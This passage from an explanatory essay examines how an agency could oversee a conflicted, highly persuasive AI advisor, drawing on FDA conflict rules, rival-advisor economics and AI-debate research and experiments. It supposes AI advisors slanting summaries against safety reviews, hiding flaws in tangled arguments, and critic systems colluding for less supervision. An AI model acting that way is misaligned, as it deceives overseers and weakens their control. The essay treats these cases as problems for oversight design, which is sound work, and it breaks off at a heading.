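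Influence before recusal is hard to avoid if the system helps with the agency's daily work. Months of summaries that mention every delay but few of the faults that safety reviews caught could convince the staff that reviews are wasteful before anyone proposes dropping one. Blankenship's influence on the West Virginia court also began before the appeal. The agency could keep the developer's system away from work on safety reviews from the start, and give the replacement the original logs instead of the first system's summaries. A waiting period might also help, since the effects of AI persuasion on political opinions faded over several months. But the staff might not forget summaries they worked with every day.

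If the system decides when to step aside, its persuasiveness becomes a problem again. It could argue that a question about test schedules is purely technical and raises no conflict of interest, and the staff would have to judge that argument. The official who keeps the register should therefore rule on conflicts without consulting the system.

In the earlier example of a highly persuasive advisor, the staff were right 52.5% of the time when half its claims were true and 86.5% of the time when nine in ten were. Suppose an independent replacement would bring them from the lower figure to the higher one, but there is a probability *q* that it secretly shares the stake and is no more truthful than the original. The expected result is then:

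accuracy = 86.5% − (34% × *q*)

If the staff would be right 70% of the time with no advisor, the replacement helps only if *q* is below about 0.49. The figures are invented, but they illustrate that a doubtful replacement can be worse than none, because staff who cannot judge its arguments will follow it whether or not its advice is good.

When no replacement is good enough, recusal becomes a ban in practice. This could easily happen at an agency that only oversees AI, where nearly every important question would fall into a conflict class. If the rule excluded only the developer's models, the agency could still use other AI advisors that were capable enough and had access to the developer's records. A rule that excluded all AI systems would be stricter than the ban, which only stops an AI from arguing about its own oversight.

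The agency can reduce this risk by arranging replacements before it needs them. It could contract with a second developer, keep a list of human experts without ties to the industry, and make access to the test logs a condition of every review. If it has done none of this by the time the developer asks to drop the review, recusing the system will leave the staff without an advisor, as a ban would.

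## Rules for conflicted members of advisory committees

Governments often need experts who are hard to replace. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) asks committees of outside specialists whether to approve new drugs, and some of the best-qualified specialists have consulted for drug companies or own their shares. An independent review for the FDA found that conflict-free committees would be slow and expensive to assemble, and perhaps unfeasible in some fields, according to The Tan Sheet's *Advisory Committees Free Of Conflicts May Be Unfeasible, FDA Review Says*. Officials therefore have several options between full membership and exclusion.

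### Balance, openness and waivers

The Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972 covers most groups of outsiders that advise US federal agencies. It requires a fair balance of viewpoints among a committee's members and safeguards against undue influence by special interests or by whoever appoints the members. Committees must also generally meet in public and open their records.

These duties have already caused a dispute over advice on AI. *Playing Both Sides* (Winters, 2022) describes the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which made recommendations to Congress and the president. Its chair was Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google with large investments in AI, and its members included executives from Google, Oracle and Amazon. The commission resisted opening its meetings until the privacy group EPIC, where Winters worked, sued and won a court order. The public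 could then read the commission's records, but Schmidt's 38-page financial disclosure stayed secret. The commission later recommended large increases in AI funding.

Section 208 of Title 18 of the US Code, a criminal law, generally bars federal employees from taking part in matters that could affect their own finances or those of a spouse or child. The law also applies to most FDA advisory committee members, who count as temporary government employees. An agency can grant a waiver if the financial interest is too small to affect the expert's work or if the need for the expert outweighs the conflict, according to *FDA Advisory Committees* (2026), a report by GAO, the US government's audit office.

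When the FDA grants a waiver to a committee member with a financial interest, it must publish the type and size of the interest and its reasons for the waiver at least 15 days before the meeting. In January 2025, for example, it let a member who owned between $25,000 and $50,000 of stock in two competing firms advise on an injection for leg pain. The FDA explained that the committee needed the member's expertise and that the stock made up less than 5% of the member's investments outside real estate.

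Public waivers don't show every case in which the FDA lets a member with a possible conflict take part. Between June 2018 and May 2025, the FDA's two opioid committees sent members 496 invitations to 17 meetings. GAO counted 15 recusals, one waiver, and seven authorizations for members who had no disqualifying financial interest but might appear partial. The FDA does not publish those authorizations. In 2019 it also withdrew its guidance on how it identifies financial conflicts, and it had not replaced it by March 2026.

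The agency considering whether to drop the safety review could copy the waiver almost unchanged. Before staff consulted the developer's AI system, the agency would publish the developer's stake and explain what it needed from the system that nobody else could supply. Need would be the only ground available, because the developer's interest in its release schedule is too large to count as a minor holding. The waiver should also name a specific task, since the agency may need the system's help navigating the incident logs but not its opinion on the review.

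### A seat without a vote

FDA committees may include a nonvoting member who represents industry. According to the regulation on FindLaw, this member speaks for the whole industry and may not argue for their own company's position. If a matter affects their employer, they must tell the committee, but they can stay and discuss it in general terms. They may not give presentations at the committee's hearings, engage in "unseemly advocacy" or try to exert "undue influence" over other members.

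A related regulation, on LegalFix, exempts industry representatives from section 208 for the industry interests they represent, partly because they "have no vote". But *Prevalence of ties to industry-funded organizations among patient and consumer representatives* (Kanter and Mankowitz, 2026) reports that the FDA has described a member's contribution to the discussion as their main impact. The FDA's voting guidance (2008) encourages chairs to bring non-voting members into the discussion before the vote, so that voters hear anything that could influence their conclusions. Members then vote simultaneously, which stops them from copying one another, but by then they have all heard the industry representative.

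In a survey of more than 400 current and former members of FDA advisory committees, 67% would let conflicted experts take part without voting, 23% would let them vote and 10% would exclude them, according to HBW Insight's *Current, Former US FDA Advisory Committee Members' Reform Idea*.

The FDA has since moved towards exclusion. In April 2025 its commissioner, citing low public trust, announced that the agency would remove industry representatives wherever the law allowed. Some will remain because statutes require non-voting representatives on certain committees, as Chan Robles' *21 C.F.R. Subpart E* indicates.

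In June 2025 the US health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., dismissed all 17 members of the federal vaccine committee, the Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices, citing conflicts of interest. He then appointed replacements. Dismissing everyone also removes members whose interests might have justified a waiver or no action, and it lets the appointing official choose a whole new committee. An overseer of AI should therefore apply its register of conflicts to each advisor separately.

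### How conflicted members vote

At a 2005 FDA meeting on three painkillers, committee members who had received consulting fees from the makers cast 93% of their votes in favour of the drugs, compared with 56% for members without conflicts. Without the conflicted members, the committee would have recommended taking two of the three drugs off the market.

*Financial Conflict of Interest Disclosure* (Lurie et al., 2006), which describes that case, found a much weaker pattern in 221 other meetings between 2001 and 2004. At least one voter declared a conflict at 73% of these. For the 76 meetings where votes on specific drugs could be analysed, the paper recounted the results without the conflicted voters. The margin became less favourable to the drug at 31 meetings, more favourable at eight and no different at four, while the rest had no conflicted voters to remove. No recommendation changed.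 The FDA's supporters took this as proof that its conflict rules were working, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Conflicts on FDA Panels Detailed*.

Lurie and colleagues also compared members within meetings with split votes. Those with any conflict were 10% more likely than their colleagues to vote for the drug. Members with ties to a competitor were 20% more likely, although that would seem to go against their interest. Only 11 meetings were suitable for testing ties to the drug's own maker, too few for a clear result. Lurie and colleagues suggest that the FDA may have screened out more of the people with strong ties to the maker, and that any tie to a drug company may indicate a favourable view of the industry.

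A larger study, *Revisiting financial conflicts of interest in FDA advisory committees* (Pham-Kanter, 2014), compared different kinds of tie using 15,739 votes by 1,379 members between 1997 and 2011. Compared with members without ties, those with ties only to the company seeking approval had 1.49 times the odds of voting in its favour, and those who sat on advisory boards for that company alone had 4.97 times the odds. Members with ties to both the company and its competitors showed no significant voting bias.

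At these odds, if a member without ties votes for the company 60% of the time, a member with ties only to that company would do so about 69% of the time, and one who also sat on its advisory board about 88%. Averaging all conflicts together hides this difference, which helps explain why the overall effect looks small. The developer's AI system has a commercial tie to one developer, so it is more like the advisory board members than like a doctor who consults for several companies.

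Neither study can measure how much conflicted members persuaded the others. Suppose a committee of 12 votes 8–4 for a drug, and three of the eight have conflicts. In a recount like Lurie's, which excludes those three votes, the result is 5–4 and the recommendation stands. But if the conflicted members had persuaded two of the other five during the discussion, the result without them in the room would have been 3–6.

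Lurie and colleagues found no relationship between a committee's share of conflicted voters and how often it favoured drugs. That is some evidence against a large group effect, but the sample was small and the researchers could not control for factors such as how forceful the chair was. The studies also don't establish whether any vote was correct, so they measure bias but not how much it harmed the FDA's decisions.

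Companies seem to value having people speak at meetings even when those speakers cannot vote. Lurie and colleagues counted 47 instances in which a drug's sponsor had flown a member of the public to a meeting to speak. *Conflicts of Interest in United States Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committees*, a systematic review, found mixed evidence that conflicts affect members' votes. It also found that public speakers with financial conflicts had three to six times the odds of giving favourable testimony. Companies may choose speakers who already like the drug, and these findings do not show whether testimony changes votes.

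### Europe's independent panel and its conflicted envoy

The EU's AI Act separates independent experts from interested parties. Its scientific panel advises the officials who enforce the Act and can alert them to serious risks from general-purpose AI models. The European Commission's *Call for expression of interest for the establishment of a scientific panel* (2025) sought 60 experts for two-year terms. Members may not work for, or have a contract with, any AI provider during their term. They must also declare their jobs, advisory roles and research funding from the previous five years, and the Commission publishes the declarations.

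Developers can still give the panel information without joining its deliberations. The panel may hold hearings with outside stakeholders to gather evidence, and it must publish the conclusions. Only a panel member can serve as rapporteur, the person responsible for preparing an opinion.

Indirect ties are harder to exclude. The Irish Council for Civil Liberties warned the Commission in *The hazard of industry influence on the independent scientific panel* (2024) that AI companies had invested heavily in academia to influence regulators. It argued that the Commission should eliminate conflicts instead of managing them, and that it could because European governments fund many excellent researchers. If too few researchers were free of conflicts, it suggested, conflicted experts could join the Act's separate advisory forum. FDA experience gives some support to this optimism, since seven of the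 16 committees that Lurie and colleagues studied kept their rate of declared conflicts at or below 20%.

But the rate of declared conflicts can be misleading. Kanter and Mankowitz searched for indirect ties among the patient and consumer representatives on FDA committees. At 38% of meetings between 2013 and 2022, at least one representative was active in an advocacy group that drug companies funded. At 11% of meetings, the sponsor of the drug under review funded the group, and committee members often did not disclose the tie at the meeting. An overseer that replaced an AI system with university experts would need to check who funds the experts' laboratories.

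The European Commission took a different approach in June 2026, when it made Jim Hagemann Snabe, chairman of the German industrial company Siemens, its special envoy for industrial AI. According to the Commission's *Commission appoints Jim Hagemann Snabe as Special Envoy for Industrial Artificial Intelligence*, the role is unpaid, runs until March 2027 and includes writing a report with policy recommendations. Snabe agreed to suspend his positions on a Google Cloud advisory board and the board of the software company C3.ai, and the Commission said it had checked that there was no conflict of interest.

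Four campaign groups disagreed, pointing out in The Good Lobby's *Revoke the appointment of the AI Envoy* (2026) that Siemens had lobbied to exclude AI in certain industrial sectors from the AI Act and that Snabe still owned C3.ai stock worth over $4 million. Forty-one members of the European Parliament also raised concerns, according to Euronews (2026). A Commission spokesperson said that specific safeguards would prevent a conflict but declined to describe them, citing data protection, according to Bluewin's *New AI advisor to the EU*. An FDA waiver would have had to include the size of the financial interest and the reasons for accepting it.

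The dispute is now before the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration in EU institutions. The Ombudsman's inquiry, *The European Commission's compliance with the EU Staff Regulations* (2026), became public in November and examines how the Commission identified and managed any conflict. The Commission argues in its defence that Snabe's report will be open to public scrutiny, according to UA.News' *EU Ombudsman investigates appointment of Siemens chair as AI envoy*. However, readers of the report may not know which options Snabe considered and left out.

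### Limits on an AI advisor

Since the AI system has no vote that the agency could take away, the agency would have to limit what advice the system may give, who may receive that advice and what the system may write.

The AI system could at first be limited to answering questions that staff had written in advance. The FDA's voting guidance recommends questions that are not leading and have few qualifiers. "Which reviews in the past three years found a fault, and where are the logs?" meets that standard and has an answer that staff can check, whereas "Is the review still worthwhile?" lets the system argue for an answer. The drawback is that staff may not know what to ask. They could add an open question that the system may answer only with a list of further records. The list could be selective, but staff would read the records themselves.

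Shorter answers would make checking easier. Suppose one claim in five is false and staff have time to check ten. If an answer contains 37 claims, as in the AI's unrestricted conversations in the debater experiments, about five false claims would go unchecked on average. If it contains 12, as when the AI was held to human limits, fewer than one would. But the shorter answer would also contain 20 fewer true claims, and one of those might have been the reason to consult the system.

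The agency could also require the system to answer only on the record. FDA rules similarly require companies to present scientific data in open session, with some exceptions. Publishing an answer would not make it less persuasive to the staff, so the agency should wait before deciding, perhaps for the 15 days that the FDA allows for waivers, to give rival developers and academics time to find errors. Some answers would reveal trade secrets or explain how to exploit a fault, and the agency would have to show those to a trusted outside examiner instead of publishing them.

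A ban on private contact is more important for an AI system than for a human expert, who can lobby only a few committee members. The system could talk to every member of staff at once and give each a different argument. To prevent this, the agency could have one official put all the questions to the system and send everyone the same answers. As under recusal, the agency would also have to keep the system out of the staff's everyday work on safety reviews. This would slow the work down, because an engineer who noticed something odd in an answer could not ask the system a follow-up question directly.

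Finally, the system should not draft the decision. Whoever writes the first draft chooses which options to include and which evidence to put first, and a busy official may change little before signing. The same applies to summaries of the evidence, so staff would have to write those too. This would take more time, and congressional staff, for example, already save time by drafting with chatbots. As a compromise, the system could point out factual errors in a finished draft, as long as it cited a record for each one and did not suggest new wording.

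Even with these limits, staff would have to judge the answers they received. They could protect themselves further by writing down a provisional decision and their reasons before reading anything from the system. Anyone who changed their mind afterwards would have to cite a log or test result that justified the change. If they could cite only the system's reasoning, colleagues who had not read its answers would review the decision.

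## Why an opposing advisor might help

Even if the agency tightly limits the system's answers, its staff still have to find the flaws in them. The agency can give that job to an opposing advisor that has a reason to do it well, such as a rival developer's AI system that argues for keeping the review. Economists have worked out when a decision maker learns more from rival advisors than from a single one. AI researchers have developed a similar idea for judges who know far less than the systems they question.

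### Rivals who can hide evidence but not forge it

Milgrom and Roberts (1986), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, studied advisors who can withhold evidence but cannot fake it. A listener who understands the subject and the advisor's motives may not need an opposing advisor. Suppose the agency knows that the developer has ten test results, and the developer shows it seven clean ones. A sceptical agency would assume the missing three are as bad as possible. If one of them shows only a minor fault, the developer is better off revealing it than letting the agency assume something worse. The same applies to the others, so the developer hides only results that are as bad as the agency already assumes.

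An agency that did not know results were missing would take the seven clean ones at face value. A rival could help if it had the other three and wanted the agency to see them. Milgrom and Roberts found that when the advisors' interests are opposed enough, competition can reduce or even remove the listener's need for background knowledge and shrewdness. Without that opposition, competition is generally not enough to protect a naive or ill-informed listener. Gentzkow and Kamenica state more exactly that at least one advisor must want the truth known, whatever it is.

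This result is encouraging for an overseer facing a very persuasive advisor, because the staff would only have to read the evidence that each side had a reason to produce, not decide who argues better. But it applies only to evidence that nobody can fake, such as a log the agency keeps. It does not apply to an AI system's claims about the log, and the more persuasive models in the political experiments tended to make more false claims.

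### Two advocates instead of one investigator

Milgrom and Roberts assumed that advisors already have the evidence. Dewatripont and Tirole (1999), in *Advocates*, considered how to get someone to look for it. As Beniers, Dur and Swank (2003) explain the argument in *Sequential Advocacy*, an employer often cannot verify how good an investigator's evidence is, so it has to base pay on the decision that follows. That makes it hard to motivate one person to search for both the pros and the cons, because an investigator who finds a strong reason on each side leaves the decision unchanged, just like one who finds nothing.

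Suppose the agency could drop the review, tighten it or leave it alone. Searching for evidence in favour of dropping it costs $10,000 and succeeds half the time, as does searching for evidence in favour of tightening it. The agency changes the review only if it receives evidence on one side and none on the other. A single investigator who earned a bonus for any change would stop after finding evidence on one side, because also finding evidence on the other would lose them the bonus. If the agency also paid a bonus for leaving the review alone, the investigator could collect it without searching.

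Now suppose the agency hires two advocates and pays each one only if the decision goes their way. When both search, each wins a quarter of the time, so a $40,000 prize earns each advocate $10,000 on average, just enough to cover the cost of their search. The agency therefore pays an average of $20,000 for both searches, which is no more than they cost.

Beniers and colleagues add that having the advocates take turns can be cheaper. If both search over a long period and one finds evidence early, the other can at best restore the status quo, and will give up unless the agency pays for that too. When they take turns, the agency can set the second advocate's prize after seeing what the first one found, but the process takes longer. This suggests letting the developer's system make its case first and then rewarding the critic for evidence that counters it.

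Developers train AI systems with rewards, even though the systems do not need wages. A system rewarded whenever users accepted its recommendation would have the same problem as the single investigator, because users are less likely to accept a recommendation when a finding complicates it.

### How debate narrows a dispute to one step

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed a contest for cases in which the advisors can lie and the judge cannot follow the whole argument. Two AI systems answer a question and take turns making short statements, and a human then picks as the winner the one that said the most useful true things. Irving and colleagues meant this mainly as a way to train AI systems, which could later answer questions without holding a debate each time, but an agency could also use it to get advice. Both uses depend on their central claim that lying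 is harder than refuting a lie.

They illustrate the method with counting the prime numbers in a huge range. The judge could never count them all but can check whether one number is prime. The same method would work on the agency's test records. Suppose the developer's system says that 3 of last year's 1,024 test runs showed dangerous behaviour, and the critic says there were more. The system must then say how many of the 3 were in the first 512 runs and how many in the last 512. If its total is wrong, at least one of those counts is wrong too, and the critic picks that half. The system then divides that half in the same way, and after ten rounds the two disagree about a single run. The staff open that run's log to see who was right. If the system's counts were all true, the critic loses.

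The judge only has to add small numbers and read one record, yet the outcome is evidence about all 1,024 runs. Irving and colleagues compare the judge to an amateur watching two professionals play Go. The amateur cannot evaluate the moves but can count the score at the end, and the winner is probably the better player.

Irving and colleagues also describe the gain from debate using complexity theory, which classifies problems by the time and memory they need. A judge who can only check a finished answer can handle problems in NP, the class whose solutions are quick to verify. If both debaters play perfectly, the same judge can handle every problem in PSPACE, which includes perfect play in a game of Go with a limited number of moves. They call this an analogy, because it assumes debaters with unlimited computing power and a judge who makes no mistakes.

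A debate stays short because it follows only one line of argument, and a debater who loses on one point loses the whole debate. This is fair when every step has to be right, as in a count, but less fair when a case rests on many weak pieces of evidence, any of which could be wrong without changing the conclusion. Irving and colleagues suggest having debaters state how confident they are in each point, so that an opponent can attack a weak point only if the debater has overstated their confidence in it.

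### Arguments too tangled to refute

A debate can narrow to the false step only if the honest side can find it. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, describe how a dishonest debater can prevent that. Suppose a number is the product of two enormous primes. Both debaters can learn from a quick test that the number is not prime, but no known method would find its factors in a reasonable time. The dishonest debater claims that the number is prime, divides all the smaller numbers into ranges, and says that none of the ranges contains a factor. The opponent knows that a range with a factor exists but not which one it is, so it picks a range at random and usually loses. This is called the obfuscated arguments problem, and it arose unplanned in earlier experiments with debate.

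The developer's system could argue that a new version is safe because each of its thousands of parts is safe. The critic might have clear evidence from the version's behaviour that something is wrong but be unable to say which part is unsafe.

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) presents a form of debate in which the honest side can always win with a manageable amount of computation. But the debaters have to write out the complete argument in a form humans could check. For a large piece of software, that would mean documenting why every line works.

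The 2025 paper gives the two debaters different jobs. One, the prover, breaks its claim into smaller claims. The other, the estimator, states how likely each smaller claim is to be true, but does not have to find the false one. The prover must then pick a claim whose probability is wrong and say whether that probability is too high or too low. The prover's reward depends on the size of the error.

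Suppose one of ten smaller claims is false and neither side knows which. The estimator can give each claim a 90% chance of being true and still be certain that they are not all true. Whichever claim the prover picks is probably true, so the estimate was only 10 percentage points too low. If the prover hides a flaw in the same way in the next round, the error shrinks to about one point. The prover gains almost nothing, so it can no longer win by hiding a flaw that neither side can find.

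But the procedure may also reject some correct arguments. An honest prover is sure to win only with a stable argument, meaning one whose conclusion does not depend on small changes in the probabilities. If two-thirds of studies find that a drug works, most studies would still support it even if a sixth of them were flawed. A chain of ten steps that must all hold is less stable, because a 5% doubt about each step could make the conclusion wrong up to half the time. In July 2026, Brown-Cohen and colleagues revised their definition of stability to correct an error in the main theorem.

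This bias towards rejection would suit the agency. If the developer's system, as the prover, could offer only a fragile argument for dropping the review, the agency would keep the review. Keeping an unnecessary review is the less dangerous mistake. But the estimator needs computing power comparable to the prover's, and that requirement grows steeply with the number of claims at each step.

For the theory to apply to the agency, the advisor and the critic must have opposed interests, similar ability and equal access to the evidence, and the staff must be able to settle the last step on which the two disagree.

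### Whether a rival developer wants the opposite

A rival developer's interests are opposed to the developer's on some facts but not others. The table applies Gentzkow and Kamenica's condition to four things the records might show.

| What the records might show | Does the developer gain if the agency knows? | Does the rival gain? |
|---|---|---|
| The developer's past reviews found little | Yes | No |
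| The developer's new version has a serious fault | No | Yes |
| Reviews delay every company's releases | Yes | Yes |
| Reviews catch faults that companies' own tests miss | No | Probably not |

The last row is the dangerous one because evidence that reviews work would help the rival win this argument but would also help the agency justify reviewing the rival's own models. A rival that expected to ask for the same exemption next year might attack the developer's new version and say nothing in favour of reviews in general. The staff would then see a fierce argument and could easily assume that it had covered everything.

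The agency could look for a critic that gains from stricter rules, such as an insurer that would have to pay for accidents. It could also pay a testing company for every serious fault that staff confirm in the logs. This company would have a reason to exaggerate, but it would earn nothing for a fault that was not there.

Opposed interests are not always best in theory. Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026) studied debaters that must learn the right answers from a judge's verdicts in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*. They found problems that cooperating debaters can learn after a fixed number of mistakes but opposed debaters can never learn. But the cooperating debaters share the goal of finding the truth, and the agency cannot assume that a system with a stake in the answer has that goal.

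### Whether the two systems would collude

Even systems from fiercely competing companies might help each other. Irving and colleagues considered rewarding both debaters when both seem honest, but warned that the two could then tell matching lies. A contest that only one side can win removes the reward for doing so, but the systems might still help each other get something they both want outside the contest, such as less supervision.

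In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) argued that designers can prevent such collusion even among systems far more capable than people. Collusion is easiest among a few similar systems that communicate freely, deal with each other repeatedly and all know that these conditions hold. It is harder among many different systems with restricted communication, especially if a single defector can ruin the plan. *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*, an essay that reprints the argument with comments from 2025, points out that these safeguards are also good engineering, since people who want reliable answers already have reasons to use several different systems and independent critics.

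Suppose each critic that knows of a fault has a 30% chance of reporting it. One critic would stay silent 70% of the time, but five critics deciding independently would all stay silent only 17% of the time. If all five had learned to stay silent in the same situations, though, they would be no better than one. They could learn this without coordinating, and there is some evidence that models from different developers share a preference for AI.

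The main objection, though unproven, is that systems much cleverer than their designers will find a way to cooperate if they would all gain by it. They might not even need to communicate, because each could predict how the others would reason and stay silent, expecting them to do the same. Only systems with exactly opposite goals would have nothing to gain from a deal, and nobody knows how to build such a pair reliably. The counterargument, also unproven, is that each system has a reason to expose the others, because it may then stay in use while the agency withdraws the rest.

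The objection is strongest against an ordinary debate, which has only two participants. If they meet repeatedly and can read each other's statements, the debate also has several features that Drexler associates with collusion. The agency could make collusion harder by consulting critics from several developers in separate conversations, not telling them who else it has asked, and keeping the review if any critic finds a fault that staff can confirm.

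### What happens when the advisor argues better

A debater that is much stronger than its opponent may tell lies that the opponent cannot refute. Irving and colleagues propose avoiding this in training by having a system debate a copy of itself. The agency would have trouble doing the same, because a copy of the developer's system would be equally able but share the developer's stake. A critic from elsewhere might be weaker, especially since the developer could choose its best model for the job.

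Chess ratings offer a way to estimate how much a mismatch matters. A player's chance of winning depends on the difference *D* between the two ratings:

chance of winning = 1 / (1 + 10^(−*D*/400))

A player who is 400 points ahead has ten-to-one odds of winning. Suppose each debater has a rating for skill in argument, and the side telling the truth gets 200 extra points because true claims are easier to defend. Suppose also that the developer's system is right half the time and the staff side with the winner.

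If the developer's system and the critic are equally skilled, whichever is telling the truth has a 200-point lead and wins 76% of the time. If the system is 400 points better, it leads by 600 points when it is right and wins 97% of the time. When it is wrong, the critic's 200 points for telling the truth reduce the system's lead to 200, and it still wins 76% of the time. If the system is right in half the cases, the staff are right in 97% of that half and 24% of the other, or about 60% overall.

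| Skill advantage | Advisor wins when right (*t*) | Advisor wins when wrong (*f*) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 24% | 76% |
| Advisor by 400 points | 97% | 76% | 60% |
| Advisor by 800 points | 99.7% | 97% | 51% |
| Critic by 400 points | 24% | 3% | 60% |

When one advisor has an 800-point lead over the other in persuasiveness, a debate between them is hardly better than a coin toss at leading the staff to the right answer. The staff hear both sides, but the more persuasive advisor nearly always wins, as it would if it had spoken alone.

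A critic 400 points stronger than the advisor also lowers accuracy to 60%, but the mistakes are different. The agency would drop only 3% of the reviews it needed and keep 76% of those it could safely have dropped. Since dropping a necessary review is worse for the agency than keeping an unnecessary one, it should prefer a critic that is too strong to one that is too weak.

The agency could also try to increase the advantage of telling the truth. If the truthful side got 400 extra points instead of 200, accuracy with an advisor 400 points ahead would rise from 60% to about 75%. These numbers are invented, and only experiments can show how large the advantage is. But giving the critic better evidence and choosing questions that come down to something the staff can check should both increase it.

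### Giving the critic the evidence

Debate cannot help if nobody can show the judge the disputed fact. Irving and colleagues give the example of two debaters arguing about a coin toss when the judge never sees the coin. In the agency's case, the developer may be the only one with the test logs. A critic without them could say that they probably contain evidence of a problem, but the staff could not tell whether the critic was right.

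Asking the developer to release the logs voluntarily might not solve this. Most earlier research on disclosure by rival advisors assumed that the advisors all know the same things. *Multi-Sender Disclosure with Costs* (Kartik, Lee and Suen, 2026) instead considers advisors who each have evidence of their own, or sometimes none, and can reveal it or stay silent. If revealing evidence takes no effort or money, adding a second advisor does not change what the first one reveals. If it does take effort or money, each advisor reveals less when there is another one, because it expects the other's evidence to move the listener towards the truth anyway. In some cases this loss outweighs what the second advisor contributes, so the listener is worse off with two advisors than with one, even if the two want opposite things.

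The effect reverses when advisors are penalized for withholding information. Each then reveals more if another advisor is present, and the listener always benefits from adding one. Kartik and colleagues mention the US road safety regulator, which fined Honda $70 million in 2015 for failing to report hundreds of death and injury claims.

Bringing in a rival's critic could give the developer a reason to hold back logs, since they can contain trade secrets that it would not want a competitor to see. The agency could run the critic on its own computers and release only the critic's report, after staff have checked it for secrets. It could also insist on full access to the logs, as it would for a replacement advisor, and fine the developer for withholding any.

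### Who settles the last step

Staff can settle the debate about the 1,024 test runs by reading a log, but they couldn't settle some other disputes about the review this way. Whether users would notice a fault within a week of release is a forecast, which no record can confirm on the day of the decision. Whether a small reduction in risk is worth a three-week delay is a question of values. In both cases, staff would have to judge the last step of the debate by how convincing it sounded, so the persuasion gap would matter again.

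Irving and colleagues list other ways a judge could fail. People tend to accept arguments for what they already believe, so a good case for keeping a review might not persuade an official who thinks reviews are wasteful. The last step of a debate might also involve ideas the judge does not understand, though the researchers hope that people can sometimes check the logic of a sentence without knowing all its terms. A debater could even try to manipulate the judge directly. The researchers would keep statements short to make this harder, and the opponent could win by pointing out the attempt.

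Mistakes by the judge do more damage when the systems are still learning. In some of the problems that Lechner and colleagues studied, each wrong verdict could cause several wrong answers later, so the debaters could be wrong much more often than the judge, even if the judge was rarely wrong. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026) point out in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* that even when the verdict is correct, a debater can still choose which truths the judge hears.

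The agency can test whether its staff can judge the debate by asking for their opinion after each statement, as Irving and colleagues suggest. If the staff are still changing their minds with every new statement at the end, the debate has not reached a point they can settle. The rules can also let a debater win by showing that nobody can answer the question yet. An agency convinced by such an argument would keep the review and find out which tests would answer the question.

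## What tests of debate and warning systems have found

Researchers have tested debate using people and weaker AI systems as judges, to represent an overseer who knows less than its advisors. They have also tested a simpler safeguard, in which a second AI system reads the conversation and warns the user.

Most tests compare debate with consultancy, in which one AI system argues for one answer and nobody opposes it. The judge can usually question the consultant, and researchers typically assign the consultant the wrong answer half the time. According to *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), judges in earlier experiments were less accurate with a consultant than with a debate. Many of the human judges' mistakes arose because the consultant obscured the relevant evidence.

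In one of those experiments, Khan and colleagues (2024) gave the debaters a text that the judge could not read. Debate helped both human and AI judges, and more persuasive debaters led to better verdicts. This suggested that an overseer could safely listen to very persuasive advisors as long as they argued in opposing pairs. But a debate can help a judge who cannot read the text simply by revealing what it says. Newer experiments mostly don't use a hidden text, and their results are more mixed.

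### People as judges

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, analysed 507 judgments by people recruited online. The questions covered ten scientific and technical topics that few non-experts know well, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. Judges chose between two statements, either read a debate or questioned a consultant, and then chose again. In the debates, two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 each defended one statement, in three turns of up to 100 words. About half the judges started with a mistaken general belief about the topic.

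Debate raised the share of correct answers from 41.3% to 57.6%. With a consultant, the share went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change that could be due to chance. The debate group started ten points lower by chance, below the 50% expected from guessing between two answers, so its 16-point gain may overstate the benefit. The groups' final scores differ by only about nine points, and 57.6% is still a poor score.

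Judges' confidence gave some indication of when to trust them. Of the people who had read a debate, 61.3% chose correctly, compared with 74% of those who rated their confidence at 75 or more out of 100. The agency could therefore drop the review only when its staff are confident. This would be less safe after hearing a single advisor, because consultancy made people more confident without making them more accurate.

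Strong opinions make the judge's task harder. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, recruited 34 people who accepted the scientific consensus on COVID-19 and 34 sceptics. Participants judged claims that experts had already checked against journal articles, in 448 debates and 448 consultancies with GPT-4o as the advisor. Their accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% with debate and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% with a consultant.

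The detailed results give *t* and *f*, the rates at which people accept an advisor's true and false claims. Before the conversation, 62% of judges already agreed with a consultant who was about to argue for the right answer, and 39% with one who was about to argue for the wrong answer. Afterwards, the figures were 84% and 63%, so the consultant moved people about as far towards false answers as towards true ones. Half of the judges who started with the right answer gave it up after talking to a consultant who argued against it.

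Debate helped mainly by keeping judges from abandoning correct answers. Judges who accepted the scientific consensus did so in 8.6% of debates, compared with 22.9% of consultancies. Sceptical judges became more accurate with either method, and the difference between the two methods could have been due to chance.

Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) found in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* that rhetoric moved human judges of AI debates by 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used it, whichever side was right.

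### Several judges instead of one

Carro's team also regrouped the judges' existing answers to calculate how often small groups would have been right by majority vote. They would have been right in 43.1% of cases before the debate and 62.5% afterwards. Giving more weight to confident judges raised the final figure to 65.3%, the highest for human judges in the study. Nobody has yet tested the method on new participants.

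Discussion added no clear benefit beyond reading the debate. When groups of two to four people talked it over for up to ten minutes, the share of correct answers went from 63.0% to 62.2%. People who discussed the question with two AI models, each defending one of the statements, improved from 54.3% to 57.1%, which could also be due to chance. The agency would probably do better to have staff record their verdicts separately and count them.

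However, voting strengthens any tendency the judges share, including a mistaken one. Suppose three people vote independently after hearing a consultant like the one in the COVID-19 experiment. When the consultant is right, each person follows it 84% of the time, and the majority does so 93% of the time. When it is wrong, the rates are 63% and 69%. Overall accuracy rises slightly, but the group accepts more false claims than one person would. An agency that mainly fears dropping a necessary review would be worse off, so it should use voting only after a procedure that leaves most staff right when the advisor is wrong. It could instead require a unanimous vote to drop a review. In this example, all three people would accept a false claim only 25% of the time, but they would also reject 41% of the true ones.

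### Weaker AI systems as judges

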